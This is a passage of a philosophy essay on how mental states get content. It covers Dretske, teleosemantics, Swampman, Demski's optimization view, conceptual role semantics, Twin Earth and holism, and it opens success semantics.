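Dretske came to think that the reason lies in how a state acquired its effects. In the 1980s he argued that a state represents C if it gained control over some bodily movement because it indicated C. Suppose that in the gatherer's first autumn, some state of hers occurs only when an edible mushroom is in front of her. Picking when the state occurs leads to good soup, and this reward strengthens the link between the state and reaching. The state now has the function of indicating edible mushrooms. When the wet leaf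 sets it off years later, it fails to perform that function.

This makes content depend on both causes and use, since the state got its use because of its causes. But under the strict definition of indication, a state can rarely acquire the job of indicating something. If a single lookalike had set the state off during that first autumn, the probability would have been below one, and the state would never have indicated edible mushrooms. Fodor doubted that real learning meets this condition often enough. Dretske could restrict the background conditions to the parts of the wood where no lookalike grows, but then he would have to explain, without assuming the answer, why only those parts count.

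Dretske himself found another difficulty, in ocean bacteria that do poorly in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. North of the equator, the direction of magnetic north slopes downwards, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim down into sediment with hardly any oxygen. If someone moves northern bacteria to the southern hemisphere, where the direction of magnetic north slopes upwards, the same magnets lead them up to the oxygen-rich surface, and they die. Someone with a bar magnet can also draw them to the surface and kill them in the northern hemisphere.

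Something seems to have gone wrong in both cases, but it is hard to say what the magnets misrepresent. If they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, they misrepresent it in both cases. If they represent magnetic north, they are correct in the southern hemisphere and wrong only near the bar magnet. If they represent the direction of the local magnetic field, whatever produces it, they are always correct. There is a case for all three, since natural selection favoured bacteria with these magnets because following the local field led to magnetic north, and magnetic north led away from oxygen.

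The same problem arises for any state that registers a distant thing by way of a nearer one. Someone sees a chair across the room by means of light on her retinas, yet she represents the chair rather than the light, since she walks over and sits on it. Dretske answered that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. The gatherer knows her mushroom by its cap, and she can learn to know it by its smell or the colour of its spores. No fixed list of nearby signs then covers everything her state indicates, and the mushroom is what the signs have in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so every creature's list closes eventually. Dretske's answer also implied that detection without learning has no content, and he later kept the learning requirement only for content that explains behaviour.

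### Frog food or something small, dark and moving

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that a symbol's content depends instead on its consumer, the system that needs the symbol to match the world in order to do its own job. For a frog, this is roughly the mechanism that aims and throws the tongue. Frogs still have that mechanism because it fed their ancestors, and it fed them only when food was where they snapped. So the frog's state has the content *frog food*, and is false when a pellet triggers it. By the same reasoning, the bacteria's magnets represent the direction of less oxygen, the only one of the three candidates that the swimming mechanism needed them to match.

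Millikan's theory doesn't require a state to be reliable, even during the period of selection. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail, and the beavers nearby dive. The splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms, provided that enough were true for diving to help beavers survive. David Papineau, a British philosopher who arrived at a similar theory in the same year, gives the example of monkeys with three alarm calls in his chapter *Teleosemantics*. Hearers run into the trees after one call, look up after another and look down after the third. Papineau argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. The first represents a leopard because running into the trees helps the hearer survive when there is a leopard, and the other two represent an eagle and a snake for the same reason.

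Theories like these belong to teleosemantics, which holds that a state's content depends on what selection, or some similar process, favoured the state or the system around it for doing. Critics object that Millikan's version puts too much into the content, since ancestral frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from a snap. Millikan can answer that these conditions stay constant while the frog's state comes and goes, so changes in the state can't correspond to changes in them. But a snap also failed to benefit the frog if the fly carried a disease or a crow stood nearby, and these conditions do vary. The theory may then imply that the state's content is *healthy food with no crow nearby*.

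In 1992 Paul Pietroski sharpened the complaint with an imaginary species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. They like the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill, where the sunrise or some flowers will produce it. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction, because it helped the kimu survive only when that was true. Pietroski found this incredible. The kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of them, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, they would hurry towards it.

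Millikan accepted the consequence. She argued that what a state represents need not be what causes it. If it had to be, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because nutrition is invisible. Carolyn Price also defends Millikan's reading of the kimu, arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. It may be a better reason, but a person can climb a hill merely to watch the sun rise, and Price's reading makes the kimu's dash to the red flag seem unreasonable.

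Karen Neander's theory, which she set out most fully in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), again bases a state's content on the system that produces it. Her central idea is the response function, which is the function of entering a certain state in response to a certain kind of thing. Natural selection can favour a visual system for doing this only if the system is causally sensitive to that kind of thing. A frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and motion, but not to nutrition. So the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, and by the same reasoning the kimu see red. The frog's detector evolved because the things it responded to were usually edible, but on Neander's view edibility is not part of what the frog sees.

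To deal with the problem of nearer and farther causes, Neander adds a second condition. A state R in a sensory system S represents C, and not some nearer cause N, if

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C, and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to N, it did so because responding to N was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog's eye responds to a pattern of light as a means of responding to the moving object, not the other way around. This makes the dependence run in one direction without appealing to Fodor's imagined changes. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports an objection from Todd Ganson. He argues that we judge distance partly from visual cues that vary with distance but aren't caused by it, so under Neander's requirement of causal sensitivity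 the resulting states couldn't represent distance.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid the choice between producer and user. Nicholas Agar holds that the frog's state represents all the properties that mattered to selection, so its content is small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez holds that it represents the natural kind that explains why those properties so often occur together, which in practice means flies. The two proposals differ on when the frog is wrong.

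| Proposal | Content of the frog's state | Frog snaps at a lead pellet | Frog snaps at a speck of meat on a moving thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | correct |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct |
| Agar | small, dark, moving food | error | correct |
| Martínez | a fly | error | error |

On Neander's account, frogs can still make mistakes. When a frog with brain damage lunges at a hand or at its own leg, something large has triggered a state that selection favoured as a response to small things.

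Fodor thought that selection could never decide among such candidates. He argued that if flies and small dark moving things always occur together in the frog's pond, snapping at one is exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for some of its effects and not for others that merely accompany them. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but animals with hearts left more offspring because of the pumping. This reply works for hearts, but it doesn't separate food from small dark moving things, because the frog got food by responding to small dark moving things, so both played a part in feeding it. Selection history includes both, and choosing between them takes a further decision about whether to look at what the producer responds to or at what the user needs.

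Neander defends her decision by appealing to vision science, in which the brain represents the surfaces of things before anything hidden behind them. Ewert's experiments with strips of card give her some support, because a scientist can explain how a toad tells one strip from another in terms of shape and direction, without mentioning nutrition. But a biologist explaining why toads with such cells did well has to mention food. Both explanations may be right, and there may be no single answer to what the frog represents. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that this would do little harm, because the indeterminacy in the frog is mild and we have good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs.

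The choice matters for the reply about concept-detectors. Suppose that one frog finds flies by sight and another, of an imaginary species, finds them by their buzz, and that both snap and feed in the same way. Millikan gives their states the same content, and Neander doesn't. If Neander is right, the two frogs' states have the same use but different content, which refutes the strong reading of the reply, that use alone fixes content. The wool-dyer who picks the same mushrooms as the cook is the reverse case. Selection shaped their eyes in the same way, so on Neander's theory their visual states are alike, and the difference that the forum commenter would see between their detectors has to be in what each woman concludes from what she sees. Neander could accept that, because she offered her theory only for perception, but a detector for *edible*, as opposed to a certain look, then needs some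 other account.

### Swampman

Millikan, Papineau and Neander all explain use, or response, by past selection. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English and goes on to write philosophy. No one can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman nevertheless recognises nobody, since he has never met anyone, and that his words mean nothing.

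Davidson's argument was based on how people learn words from the things around them, but teleosemantics leads to the same result. No process of selection or learning shaped Swampman's states, so none of them has a function, and none is about anything. Many people find this very hard to believe. They think that when Swampman says the swamp smells, he is surely talking about the swamp.

Millikan and Neander accept the result and try to explain why it seems so wrong. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye comes about without selection, so we take intricate structure as a sign of purpose, and the habit misleads us in an imaginary case where the structure is an accident. Dretske illustrated the point by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car, a Tercel. The copy is perfect except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the level in the "tank". The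 gauge isn't failing at any task, because nobody designed it to measure anything, but we are still tempted to call it broken.

Defenders also compare content with water. Water is H₂O, so a different liquid with the same look and taste would not be water, though in 1700 it was natural to think it would be. Similarly, perhaps content is a product of history, and a Swampman with thoughts only seems possible. Papineau makes a weaker claim. He allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that teleosemantics concerns what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up too much, because if a creature could have contentful states with no selection behind them, selection doesn't seem to be what having content consists in.

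The comparison with gauges and eyes is persuasive about functions but less persuasive about minds, because of consciousness. If Swampman's brain is physically the same as Davidson's, many philosophers would expect him to have the same sensations. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is a state about something. Neander and Papineau reply that a being could have sensations without any states that have content, and Dretske denied that an exact physical copy must have the same sensations.

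One can also explain content by functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. On this account Swampman's states have content from the first moment. The forum reply about concept-detectors leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. It relies on improvements that the agent could recognise, and never mentions how the detector came to be there. A swamp-gatherer who walked out of the same swamp with the cook's knowledge of gills and her wish to avoid poison would have the same reason as the cook to stop picking the lookalike. So "use" in the reply doesn't mean past selection, and someone who accepts Millikan's answer about Swampman has to reject the strong reading.

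### What a process optimizes a symbol to reflect

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes about AI alignment, tried to keep what is useful in teleosemantics without tying it to biology. In *Teleosemantics!* (2023), he proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. The process might be evolution or a person choosing words. Demski traces a language model's purposes back through its training procedure to the people who designed it, and from them to evolution, but he sees no need to include evolution in the definition.

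His main argument concerns a problem that one of Dai's readers had noticed, that a match runs both ways. A good map carries information about a coastline, and the coastline carries information about the map. In information theory, the mutual information between two things measures how much we learn about one from the other, and it is symmetric, so for a map M and a territory T

I(M; T) = I(T; M).

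Yet the map is about the coast, and not the reverse. Demski's explanation is that when the two don't fit, the mapmaker changes the map and not the coast. His account also allows a picture to be about something it gets entirely wrong. A blindfolded man who believes he is in London when he is in Paris may have a detailed picture of his surroundings that doesn't match them anywhere. If a picture were about whatever it fits best, it is unclear what his would be about. On Demski's view, it is about the streets around him, because his mind has been trying to match it to them.

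The definition also separates what a sentence means from what a hearer can infer from it, as Dai had wanted to do with rain and puddles. If someone says your hair is a mess, you may conclude that she dislikes you, but her sentence is about your hair because she chose the words to fit it. Lies are harder to explain, because a liar who says that the sun is green has not chosen the sentence for its accuracy, yet it still means that the sun is green. Demski answers that a whole community works to keep its words accurate, by correcting people who misuse them and disapproving of liars. Someone who says "wire" for a hose means the hose, but the word still doesn't mean that, because the community's much stronger process works against the mistaken use.

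This gives the producer's side the clear task of making the symbol accurate, and it explains what the hail lacked. It doesn't settle what the frog sees, because evolution optimized the frog's state to correlate with small dark moving things and, by that means, with food, and Demski's definition gives no reason to prefer either description.

In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski discusses Davidson's case and distinguishes two senses of "optimized". In the historical sense, something is optimized when a process actually optimized it. In the structural sense, it is optimized when it has the structure one would predict if it served a purpose, whatever its origin. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the structural sense. The same is true of a cloud of gas whose particles happen, somewhere in the universe, to spell out "1+1=2" for an instant, a case like the hailstorm but with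 no calculator involved. Demski concludes that one can choose either sense, but that each has a drawback. The historical sense denies meaning to Swampman as well as the gas, while the structural sense grants it to both.

He mentions a way to soften the historical choice. Even if Swampman's thoughts begin without meaning, his brain immediately starts checking them against what he sees and correcting them, so they soon have a history of optimization provided by his own brain. The gas disperses before it can acquire such a history. This reply is probably the best one a historical theory has to Swampman, because it limits the strange result to his first moments. Dretske can use it too, since he let learning during an individual's life determine meaning, but anyone who counts only evolution cannot.

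James Diacoumis, whose comment had prompted the post, wanted to distinguish Swampman from the gas without appealing to history. Swampman has one mechanism that produces states and another that acts on them, connected as they are in an ordinary person, and the gas has neither. If somebody reads the gas, the meaning is in that person. Diacoumis conceded that this approach has a weakness, because a selection history identifies which user a state evolved to serve, and without one a state may have several users with different needs.

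### The user that selection needs

In a March preprint, *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) questions whether selection can explain the arrangement of producer and user at all. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have states that represent anything. Large language models prompted the question, because they perform well without clearly having gone through this transition, but the argument is about theories of mind in general.

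Wu grants that natural selection assumes nothing about representation, but points out that a view like Millikan's requires more than selection. For a state to have content, selection must have favoured the mechanism that produces it, and something further along must use the state as a guide. A lineage that meets the second condition already has the organization that makes states count as representations, and selection then settles which content each state has. Wu finds the same problem in Dretske's account of learning, since a state can come to control a movement because of what it indicates only in a creature already built to let its inner states take control in that way.

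Teleosemantics aims to explain why a state has one content and not another, and Wu doesn't claim that it is mistaken about this. If the argument is meant to criticize teleosemantics as a theory of how representation began, it depends on how much the first user had to be able to do. Suppose an early animal had a single light-sensitive cell that happened to connect to a muscle. When a shadow passed, the cell fired, the muscle twitched, and the animal moved and sometimes escaped. Selection could preserve the connection even if the muscle didn't treat the cell's activity as being about anything. Over many generations, both ends of the connection could become more elaborate together, and it might be arbitrary to say when the muscle became a user. Millikan could give this account without assuming a representation at the start.

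Wu has an answer, because the paper sets a higher standard for the states it wants explained. Such a state must be able to misrepresent, and the system's own organization, not just an outside observer, must register the failure. A twitching muscle and a frog that keeps snapping at pellets don't meet that standard. The gatherer does, because she can find out that she has picked the wrong mushroom and change what she looks for. The forum commenter described a detector in that kind of agent and took the rest of the agent for granted. Wu's argument therefore doesn't challenge the comment as an account of what a detector in a working agent is about, but using the comment to explain how the first such agent arose would also require explaining what uses the detector.

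## Meaning as role in reasoning

Neander's theory covers how a mushroom looks to the gatherer, but not her judgement that it is edible. The content of that judgement may lie in how she uses it. She expects the mushroom not to harm her, and she puts it in her basket unless she finds a sign of poison, in which case she withdraws the judgement. Conceptual role semantics is the family of theories on which a state's role in perception, inference and action fixes its content.

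Much of the case for these theories comes from what simple detectors seem to lack. A thermostat responds reliably to warmth by switching off the boiler, but hardly anyone thinks it has the concept of warmth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a person who has the concept of red must be able to respond to red things and must also know, for example, that whatever is red is coloured and isn't blue.

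### Sellars, Harman and Block

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars was probably the first to develop this idea into a systematic theory. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) holds that when we report what someone said, we classify the utterance by its function. "Cheval" means horse because it plays roughly the same role in French as "horse" does in English. He finds three kinds of learned pattern in every language.

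1. People respond to what is in front of them with suitable words, as when someone looks at a red table and says "This table is red". Sellars calls this a language entry transition.
2. People pass from some sentences to others, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder". This is an intra-linguistic move.
3. People act on some sentences. Someone thinks "I will now raise my hand", and the hand goes up. This is a language departure transition.

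Children follow these patterns before they understand any rule, because the adults who train them know the rules and encourage the right responses. Sellars thought that the combinations people learn to avoid matter even more than the ones they learn to produce. If Tom utters "It is not raining" but is also willing to think aloud "It is raining and it is not raining", then he has not really said that it is not raining.

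Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves and transitions are. This is a serious gap, because we ordinarily say that people draw an inference because of what their thoughts mean, and a theory that explains meaning by these moves cannot rely on that explanation. Normativists start from the moves people ought to make and treat that "ought" as basic, while naturalists start from the moves people do make or would make. The forum comment about concept-detectors doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it describes how a detector ought to work but explains that "ought" in terms of improvements the agent could recognise.

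Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, applied the theory to thought instead of speech in a 1987 paper, which the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics* reproduces in part. He argued that the use of symbols in calculation is more basic than their use in conversation. Someone adding up a column of figures, for example, is usually not telling anybody anything. He also argued that concepts have regular roles but most beliefs don't. A belief that you have bathed in cola would have a clear content but no obvious use, so its content must come from the uses of the concepts in it.

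Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, treats roles as causal and insists that they be described without mentioning meanings. Block's example is a symbol for "if … then" in an inner language of the brain. Suppose the brain contains the sentence "if Felix is a cat, then Felix is an animal". When it also contains "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal". When it contains "Felix is not an animal", it tends not to add "Felix is a cat". The question of whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat". Causes and effects unrelated to reasoning or decisions are not part of the role.

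### Defining a role with variables

A state's role consists of its relations to other states, which have roles of their own, so definitions may be circular. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, gives the example of Newtonian mechanics. Nobody can define "force", "mass" or "momentum" without using some of the others, and students learn them together by solving problems.

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way round this in 1929, and David Lewis later turned it into a general method of definition. Write down a theory T of how all the agent's states affect one another, and how they depend on what reaches the senses and lead to movement. Then replace the name of each state with a variable, so that the theory becomes T(x₁, …, xₙ). To define the role of the state whose name stood in place *k*, say that

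y plays role *k* in the agent if and only if there are states x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y = xₖ.

In words, some set of states does everything that the theory describes, and y is the one in the *k*th place. The definition covers all the states at once and doesn't use their names, so applying it doesn't require knowing what the states mean.

For "and" we need only one variable, C, for a symbol that joins two thoughts. On Harman's account, if logical concepts depend entirely on reasoning, C means "and" if a thinker has these dispositions:

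- from P and Q, to accept C(P, Q);
- from C(P, Q), to accept P;
- from C(P, Q), to accept Q.

A symbol for "or" fails this test, because someone who accepts that a mushroom is edible or poisonous doesn't have to accept that it is edible. If the three moves never lead from truth to falsehood, they also determine when C(P, Q) is true. The first move makes it true whenever P and Q are both true, and the other two make it false whenever either is false. These inference rules therefore give the whole role of "and", without perception or action.

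Even with "and", real thinkers don't always draw the inferences associated with the word. Suppose the gatherer has sorted a hundred mushrooms and is 99 per cent sure that each one is edible. If her chances of error are independent, the probability that all of them are edible is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. She may accept each of the hundred claims but not all of them joined by "and", and this wouldn't show that she misunderstands the word. Harman answers that the dispositions are only tendencies, which other considerations can override, and he denies that people accept claims on probability alone.

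The meaning of "berry" depends on more than inference rules. Suppose the gatherer looks for berries on her way home, and that this is a crude theory of three of her states, B, G and U.

1. A small, round, shiny patch among leaves in her field of view tends to switch on B.
2. A patch of green in the same place tends to switch on G.
3. B and G together tend to switch on U.
4. When her stomach is empty and B is on without U, her hand tends to reach out and pick.

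B is her state for berries, G for green and U for unripe. The third line uses Harman's observation that greenness is a sign of unripeness in certain fruits. If we replace B, G and U with x, y and z, her berry state is whichever state takes the place of x when three states together fit all four lines.

If we keep only the third line, which is the only inference, the definition fits any state that combines with a second to switch on a third. Her state for dark clouds also fits, because it combines with her state for a west wind to make her expect rain. Adding more inferences would rule out many of these other states, but the definition would still describe only a pattern, and many things can share a pattern, as Newman pointed out against Russell. The first, second and fourth lines connect the pattern to fruit and hands.

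### Tonk

We can write down a role for a symbol that seems to have no coherent meaning. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior introduced "tonk", which has two rules:

- from A, infer "A tonk B";
- from "A tonk B", infer B.

The first rule resembles a rule for "or" and the second a rule for "and". Together they let someone infer anything from anything. From "this is a mushroom" the gatherer could infer "this is a mushroom tonk the wood is on fire", and from that "the wood is on fire". Romero Rodríguez explains that this also requires inferences to be transitive, so that whatever follows from a conclusion follows from its premises. The American logician Nuel Belnap noted that tonk's rules might be compatible with other kinds of logical consequence. But an agent who plans a day in the wood has to chain inferences, so giving up transitivity would be of little help to her.

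Belnap proposed that a new logical symbol must not allow any new inferences between sentences that don't contain it. "And" passes this test and "tonk" fails it. But the test would be too strict for most other concepts. "Berry" is useful to the gatherer because it lets her infer how a thing will taste from how it looks, which she might not have been able to do without it.

Most philosophers think tonk refutes the view that any set of inference rules gives a symbol a meaning and is automatically valid. *Talking with Tonkers* argues against this consensus. One possible defence of the view is that people who really used tonk would infer every sentence from every other, so their sentence "the wood is on fire" would not have the same role as ours. They could infer it without drawing a false conclusion about fire, because the sentence would not be about fire. But this defence gives tonk a meaning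 by changing the meaning of everything else, and people could not use the resulting language to work out when to leave a burning wood.

A detector can have a similar fault. Suppose any brown object switches on one of the gatherer's states, which then makes her treat the object as safe to eat. The state has a definite role, but an object's being brown doesn't justify treating it as safe. She could repair the state so that only edible things switch it on, or so that it only makes her take a closer look. The first repair suggests that the state was about food, and the second that it was about brown things. The state's present role doesn't show which repair would restore its original meaning and which would replace it.

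### Narrow and long-armed roles

When lines 1 and 4 of the theory of "berry" mention light and muscles, the role stops at the edge of the gatherer's body. Block calls such roles "short-armed" and says they fix the narrow meaning of a state, the part that is "in the head". Harman's roles are "long-armed" because they include relations to the things people perceive and act on, and to things in the past and future.

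Narrow meaning is good for explaining what people do. If Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps aside. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is if he has forgotten that he is Ned Block. The two thoughts are about the same man and the same danger, but they have different roles in his reasoning. When you and Block each think "I am in danger", your thoughts are about different people but have the same role, so you both jump.

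In 1975 Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that narrow roles leave out part of meaning. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where many people on Earth have atom-for-atom duplicates, if we ignore the water in human bodies. As *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* describes it, the liquid in Twin Earth's rivers and taps looks, smells and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but is a different chemical, XYZ. The people there call it "water". Putnam held that our word refers to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, even among people who know no chemistry.

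The duplicates have the same narrow role for "water", so if Putnam is right, narrow role does not fix what the word is about. Block agrees, and gives meaning two factors. The narrow factor works like a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives a reference:

f(Earth) = H₂O,  f(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The other factor is a theory of reference, perhaps a causal one, that explains how the surroundings supply these values. Narrow role therefore isn't content, if "content" means what determines whether a state is mistaken. Block doesn't mind if readers call it a "determinant of meaning" instead.

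Harman's long-armed roles already differ between the two planets, since one involves H₂O and the other XYZ. Block tests this version with a traveller from Earth who lands in a sea on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water". The traveller's perception and action now involve XYZ, which suggests that the message is true. Putnam would call it false. Harman agrees with Putnam, saying that a concept's role depends on its normal context, which for the traveller is still Earth.

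Block complains that Harman keeps adding pieces of a theory of reference to his account of a word's role. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms, and Harman explains this by including experts' knowledge in the role of that person's word. People can also refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation that they misunderstood, so the role of the name would have to include a chain of speakers going back to ancient Greece. If we remove everything outside the skin, we are left with Block's narrow role, and he suspects that the disagreement is only verbal. But for a theory of detectors, the appeal to a normal context raises the same difficulty that Dretske had with background conditions, because someone has to specify how long the traveller must live on Twin Earth before it becomes the normal context.

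The commenter's phrase "the role the symbol plays in agent's algorithm" most naturally means a narrow role, one that doesn't depend on the agent's surroundings, because two agents can run the same algorithm in different surroundings. The duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth run the same algorithm, so on the strong reading of the comment their states must have the same content. Putnam's argument counts against that reading. A defender could count the water as part of the role, but the difference in content would then come from the agent's surroundings and not from the algorithm.

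The argument doesn't apply equally to every concept. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* lists its conditions, one of which is that the word is meant to name a natural kind. If the gatherer's detector is for whatever is good to eat, a change to a species with the same taste and nourishment needn't change the detector's content. The content does change if she is a botanist who wants one particular species. Which case applies depends on how she would react if told that her mushrooms belonged to two species. So her algorithm may determine whether hidden differences in the world matter to a concept, even when it can't determine what the world contains. This is a substantial contribution from use to content, and it fits the weak reading.

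Putnam's verdict may also be less widely shared than philosophers assume. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report that people use two sets of criteria to classify natural kinds, only one of which concerns deep causal properties. If "is it water?" has two reasonable answers on Twin Earth, the case against narrow roles is weaker. It doesn't disappear, because one of those answers still depends on chemistry that the duplicates don't know.

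### Fodor and Lepore's argument from holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism* (1992), attack roles of both kinds. Their argument has five premises.

1. A concept's content is its conceptual role.
2. Every inference that an agent is disposed to draw with a concept belongs to its role.
3. Which inferences an agent is disposed to draw depends on what the agent believes.
4. No two agents have exactly the same beliefs.
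5. Whenever an agent learns something, its beliefs change.

The first four premises imply that no two agents share a concept. If we replace the fourth with the fifth, they imply that no agent keeps a concept after learning anything. The method of variables shows why one difference affects every concept. The definition of each role contains the whole theory T, so if the gatherer learns one new fact about spores, the clause that describes its effects enters the definition of "berry" as well.

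Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, quotes further consequences listed by Fodor and Lepore, including that translation is impossible and that nobody ever changes their mind. To change her mind about whether a mushroom is edible, the gatherer has to reject the same thought she used to accept. But if her concepts change with her beliefs, the thought she rejects is a new one.

Many philosophers would give up the second premise. Someone who infers "dangerous" from "tiger" seems to differ from other people only in beliefs about tigers, while someone who refuses to infer "animal" seems not to understand the word. Traditionally, only analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone, count toward a word's meaning. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that separating analytic inferences from others serves no purpose in science. Others have tried to draw the line differently.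 Christopher Peacocke counts the inferences that thinkers find "primitively compelling", such as those for "and", and Paul Horwich counts the regularities in a word's use that explain the rest of its use.

But if too few inferences count toward meaning, different concepts become indistinguishable. Block points out that if only the analytic inferences count, "cat" and "dog" get the same role. Both imply "animal", and each excludes the other, so we could swap the two variables without changing anything. We can separate them by how cats and dogs look and sound, but then some facts about appearance have to count as part of the meaning, and appearances vary. Aydede (1993) argues that theories of narrow content are either destructively holistic or give no way to tell when two people's contents are the same.

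Harman and Block have suggested that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. Two gatherers can cooperate if they make nearly all the same inferences with the word "edible". Fodor and Lepore reply that this takes shared concepts for granted. To count the inferences two gatherers share, we must already know whether "gills" means the same to both, which is the kind of question we were trying to answer. The method of variables offers a partial answer, because the parts of the theory that describe light on the retina or movements of the hand need no translation. We could match two people's networks at these inputs and outputs, then compare how well the networks line up as a whole. This makes sameness of meaning a matter of degree, and gives up the ordinary idea that one person can assert exactly what another denies.

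Rapaport, who holds that manipulating symbols is enough for meaning, accepts that no two people ever mean the same by their words. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought it would be fatal if they did. Someone who has walked down Piccadilly attaches more meaning to its name than someone who has never been to London, and if both had to mean the same by it, travellers could not tell people at home anything new. Rapaport argues that people still understand one another because they negotiate. If Cassie, his model agent, uses a word oddly, another agent named Oscar can ask her what she meant. They ignore small misunderstandings and talk through large ones until each can predict what the other will say and do. This is a plausible account of how people cooperate in conversation, but it does not refute Fodor and Lepore's conclusion about meaning.

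### Keeping a concept while refining it

Holism is a special problem for the forum comment, which explains misrepresentation by tying a detector's content to how its owner would improve it. Suppose the gatherer learns to check the gills, and her detector stops switching on for the poisonous lookalike. We want to say that the detector used to make a mistake and no longer does. But the change also gives the detector a new role. If every change of role changes its content, as holism implies, then the old and new detectors are about different things, and the old one may never have been wrong.

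Counting only some inferences often won't help, because refining a concept can change those inferences too. A beginner may recognise the mushroom by the colour of its cap, and everything else she does with the concept may depend on that. As an expert, she may rely on the spores and treat the cap as a rough guide. On Horwich's proposal, her concept would change when she had learned most about the mushroom.

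Similarity doesn't help for long, because small differences add up. If each season's lessons change one in twenty of her inferences at random, about 36 per cent of the original ones remain untouched after twenty seasons. Her concept each season closely resembles the previous one, but the last may have little in common with the first. Negotiation doesn't help either, because she can't ask her earlier self what she meant.

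Kripke's puzzle about addition raises the same issue for a single answer. Someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5 may be making a mistake about addition or giving the correct answer for some other function. Knowing whether they would later correct the answer may not settle which, because, as Block notes, it is hard to say what distinguishes correcting an old practice from changing to a new one. Some philosophers also suspect that two people could share all their dispositions to correct themselves and still mean different functions.

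In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Sally Haslanger (2020) draws a related distinction between two kinds of deliberate attempts to improve concepts. Epistemic amelioration, which we can read as a better grasp of the same content, differs from semantic amelioration, which changes the content itself. She defends some semantic amelioration, but admits that it is somewhat obscure why anyone should improve a concept rather than replace it. The gatherer's lesson about gills looks like epistemic amelioration, but to describe it that way, we need something that stays fixed while her detector changes.

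Reference to the same species of mushroom would provide a fixed point. Block uses shared reference in this way to explain how he and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could both mean the same thing by "water". But then the surroundings fix part of the content, and the strong reading fails. A defender of the strong reading has to find the fixed point inside the agent, perhaps in the result that all her refinements are heading towards, or in the aims that make her want to refine the detector.

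## Meaning as role in choice

Over twenty autumns, the gatherer can change nearly every inference she draws about mushrooms and still have the same aim, a meal that won't make her ill. Success semantics uses aims like this to explain content. It holds that a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on the belief succeed.

### From Ramsey's chicken to Whyte's principle

The theory goes back to Frank Ramsey, who also devised the method of defining roles with variables. In his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), he described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. Ramsey suggested that the behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and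 only if, they are poisonous. The chicken stays healthy by avoiding poisonous caterpillars, but misses a meal by avoiding harmless ones. More generally, a set of actions counts as a belief that *p* if *p* is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful.

On this view, a belief can be helpful to have and still be false. A sick man may find comfort in the false belief that he is well, but the comfort comes from having the belief. Acting on it by throwing away his medicine does him no good.

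The chicken may not satisfy Ramsey's condition as neatly as he thought. Some of the caterpillars might contain no poison but have spines that would injure the chicken's throat. Avoiding those would still be useful, so poison isn't strictly necessary for avoidance to be useful. If all the chicken ever does with these caterpillars is avoid them, its belief is probably closer to "bad to eat" than to "poisonous".

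In 1990 the philosopher J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs, and to every desire that a belief might combine with. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's principle, which we can write as follows:

A belief combines with a desire to cause an action. B is the belief that *p* if and only if *p* is the condition that guarantees this action would fulfil the desire, whichever desire B were combined with.

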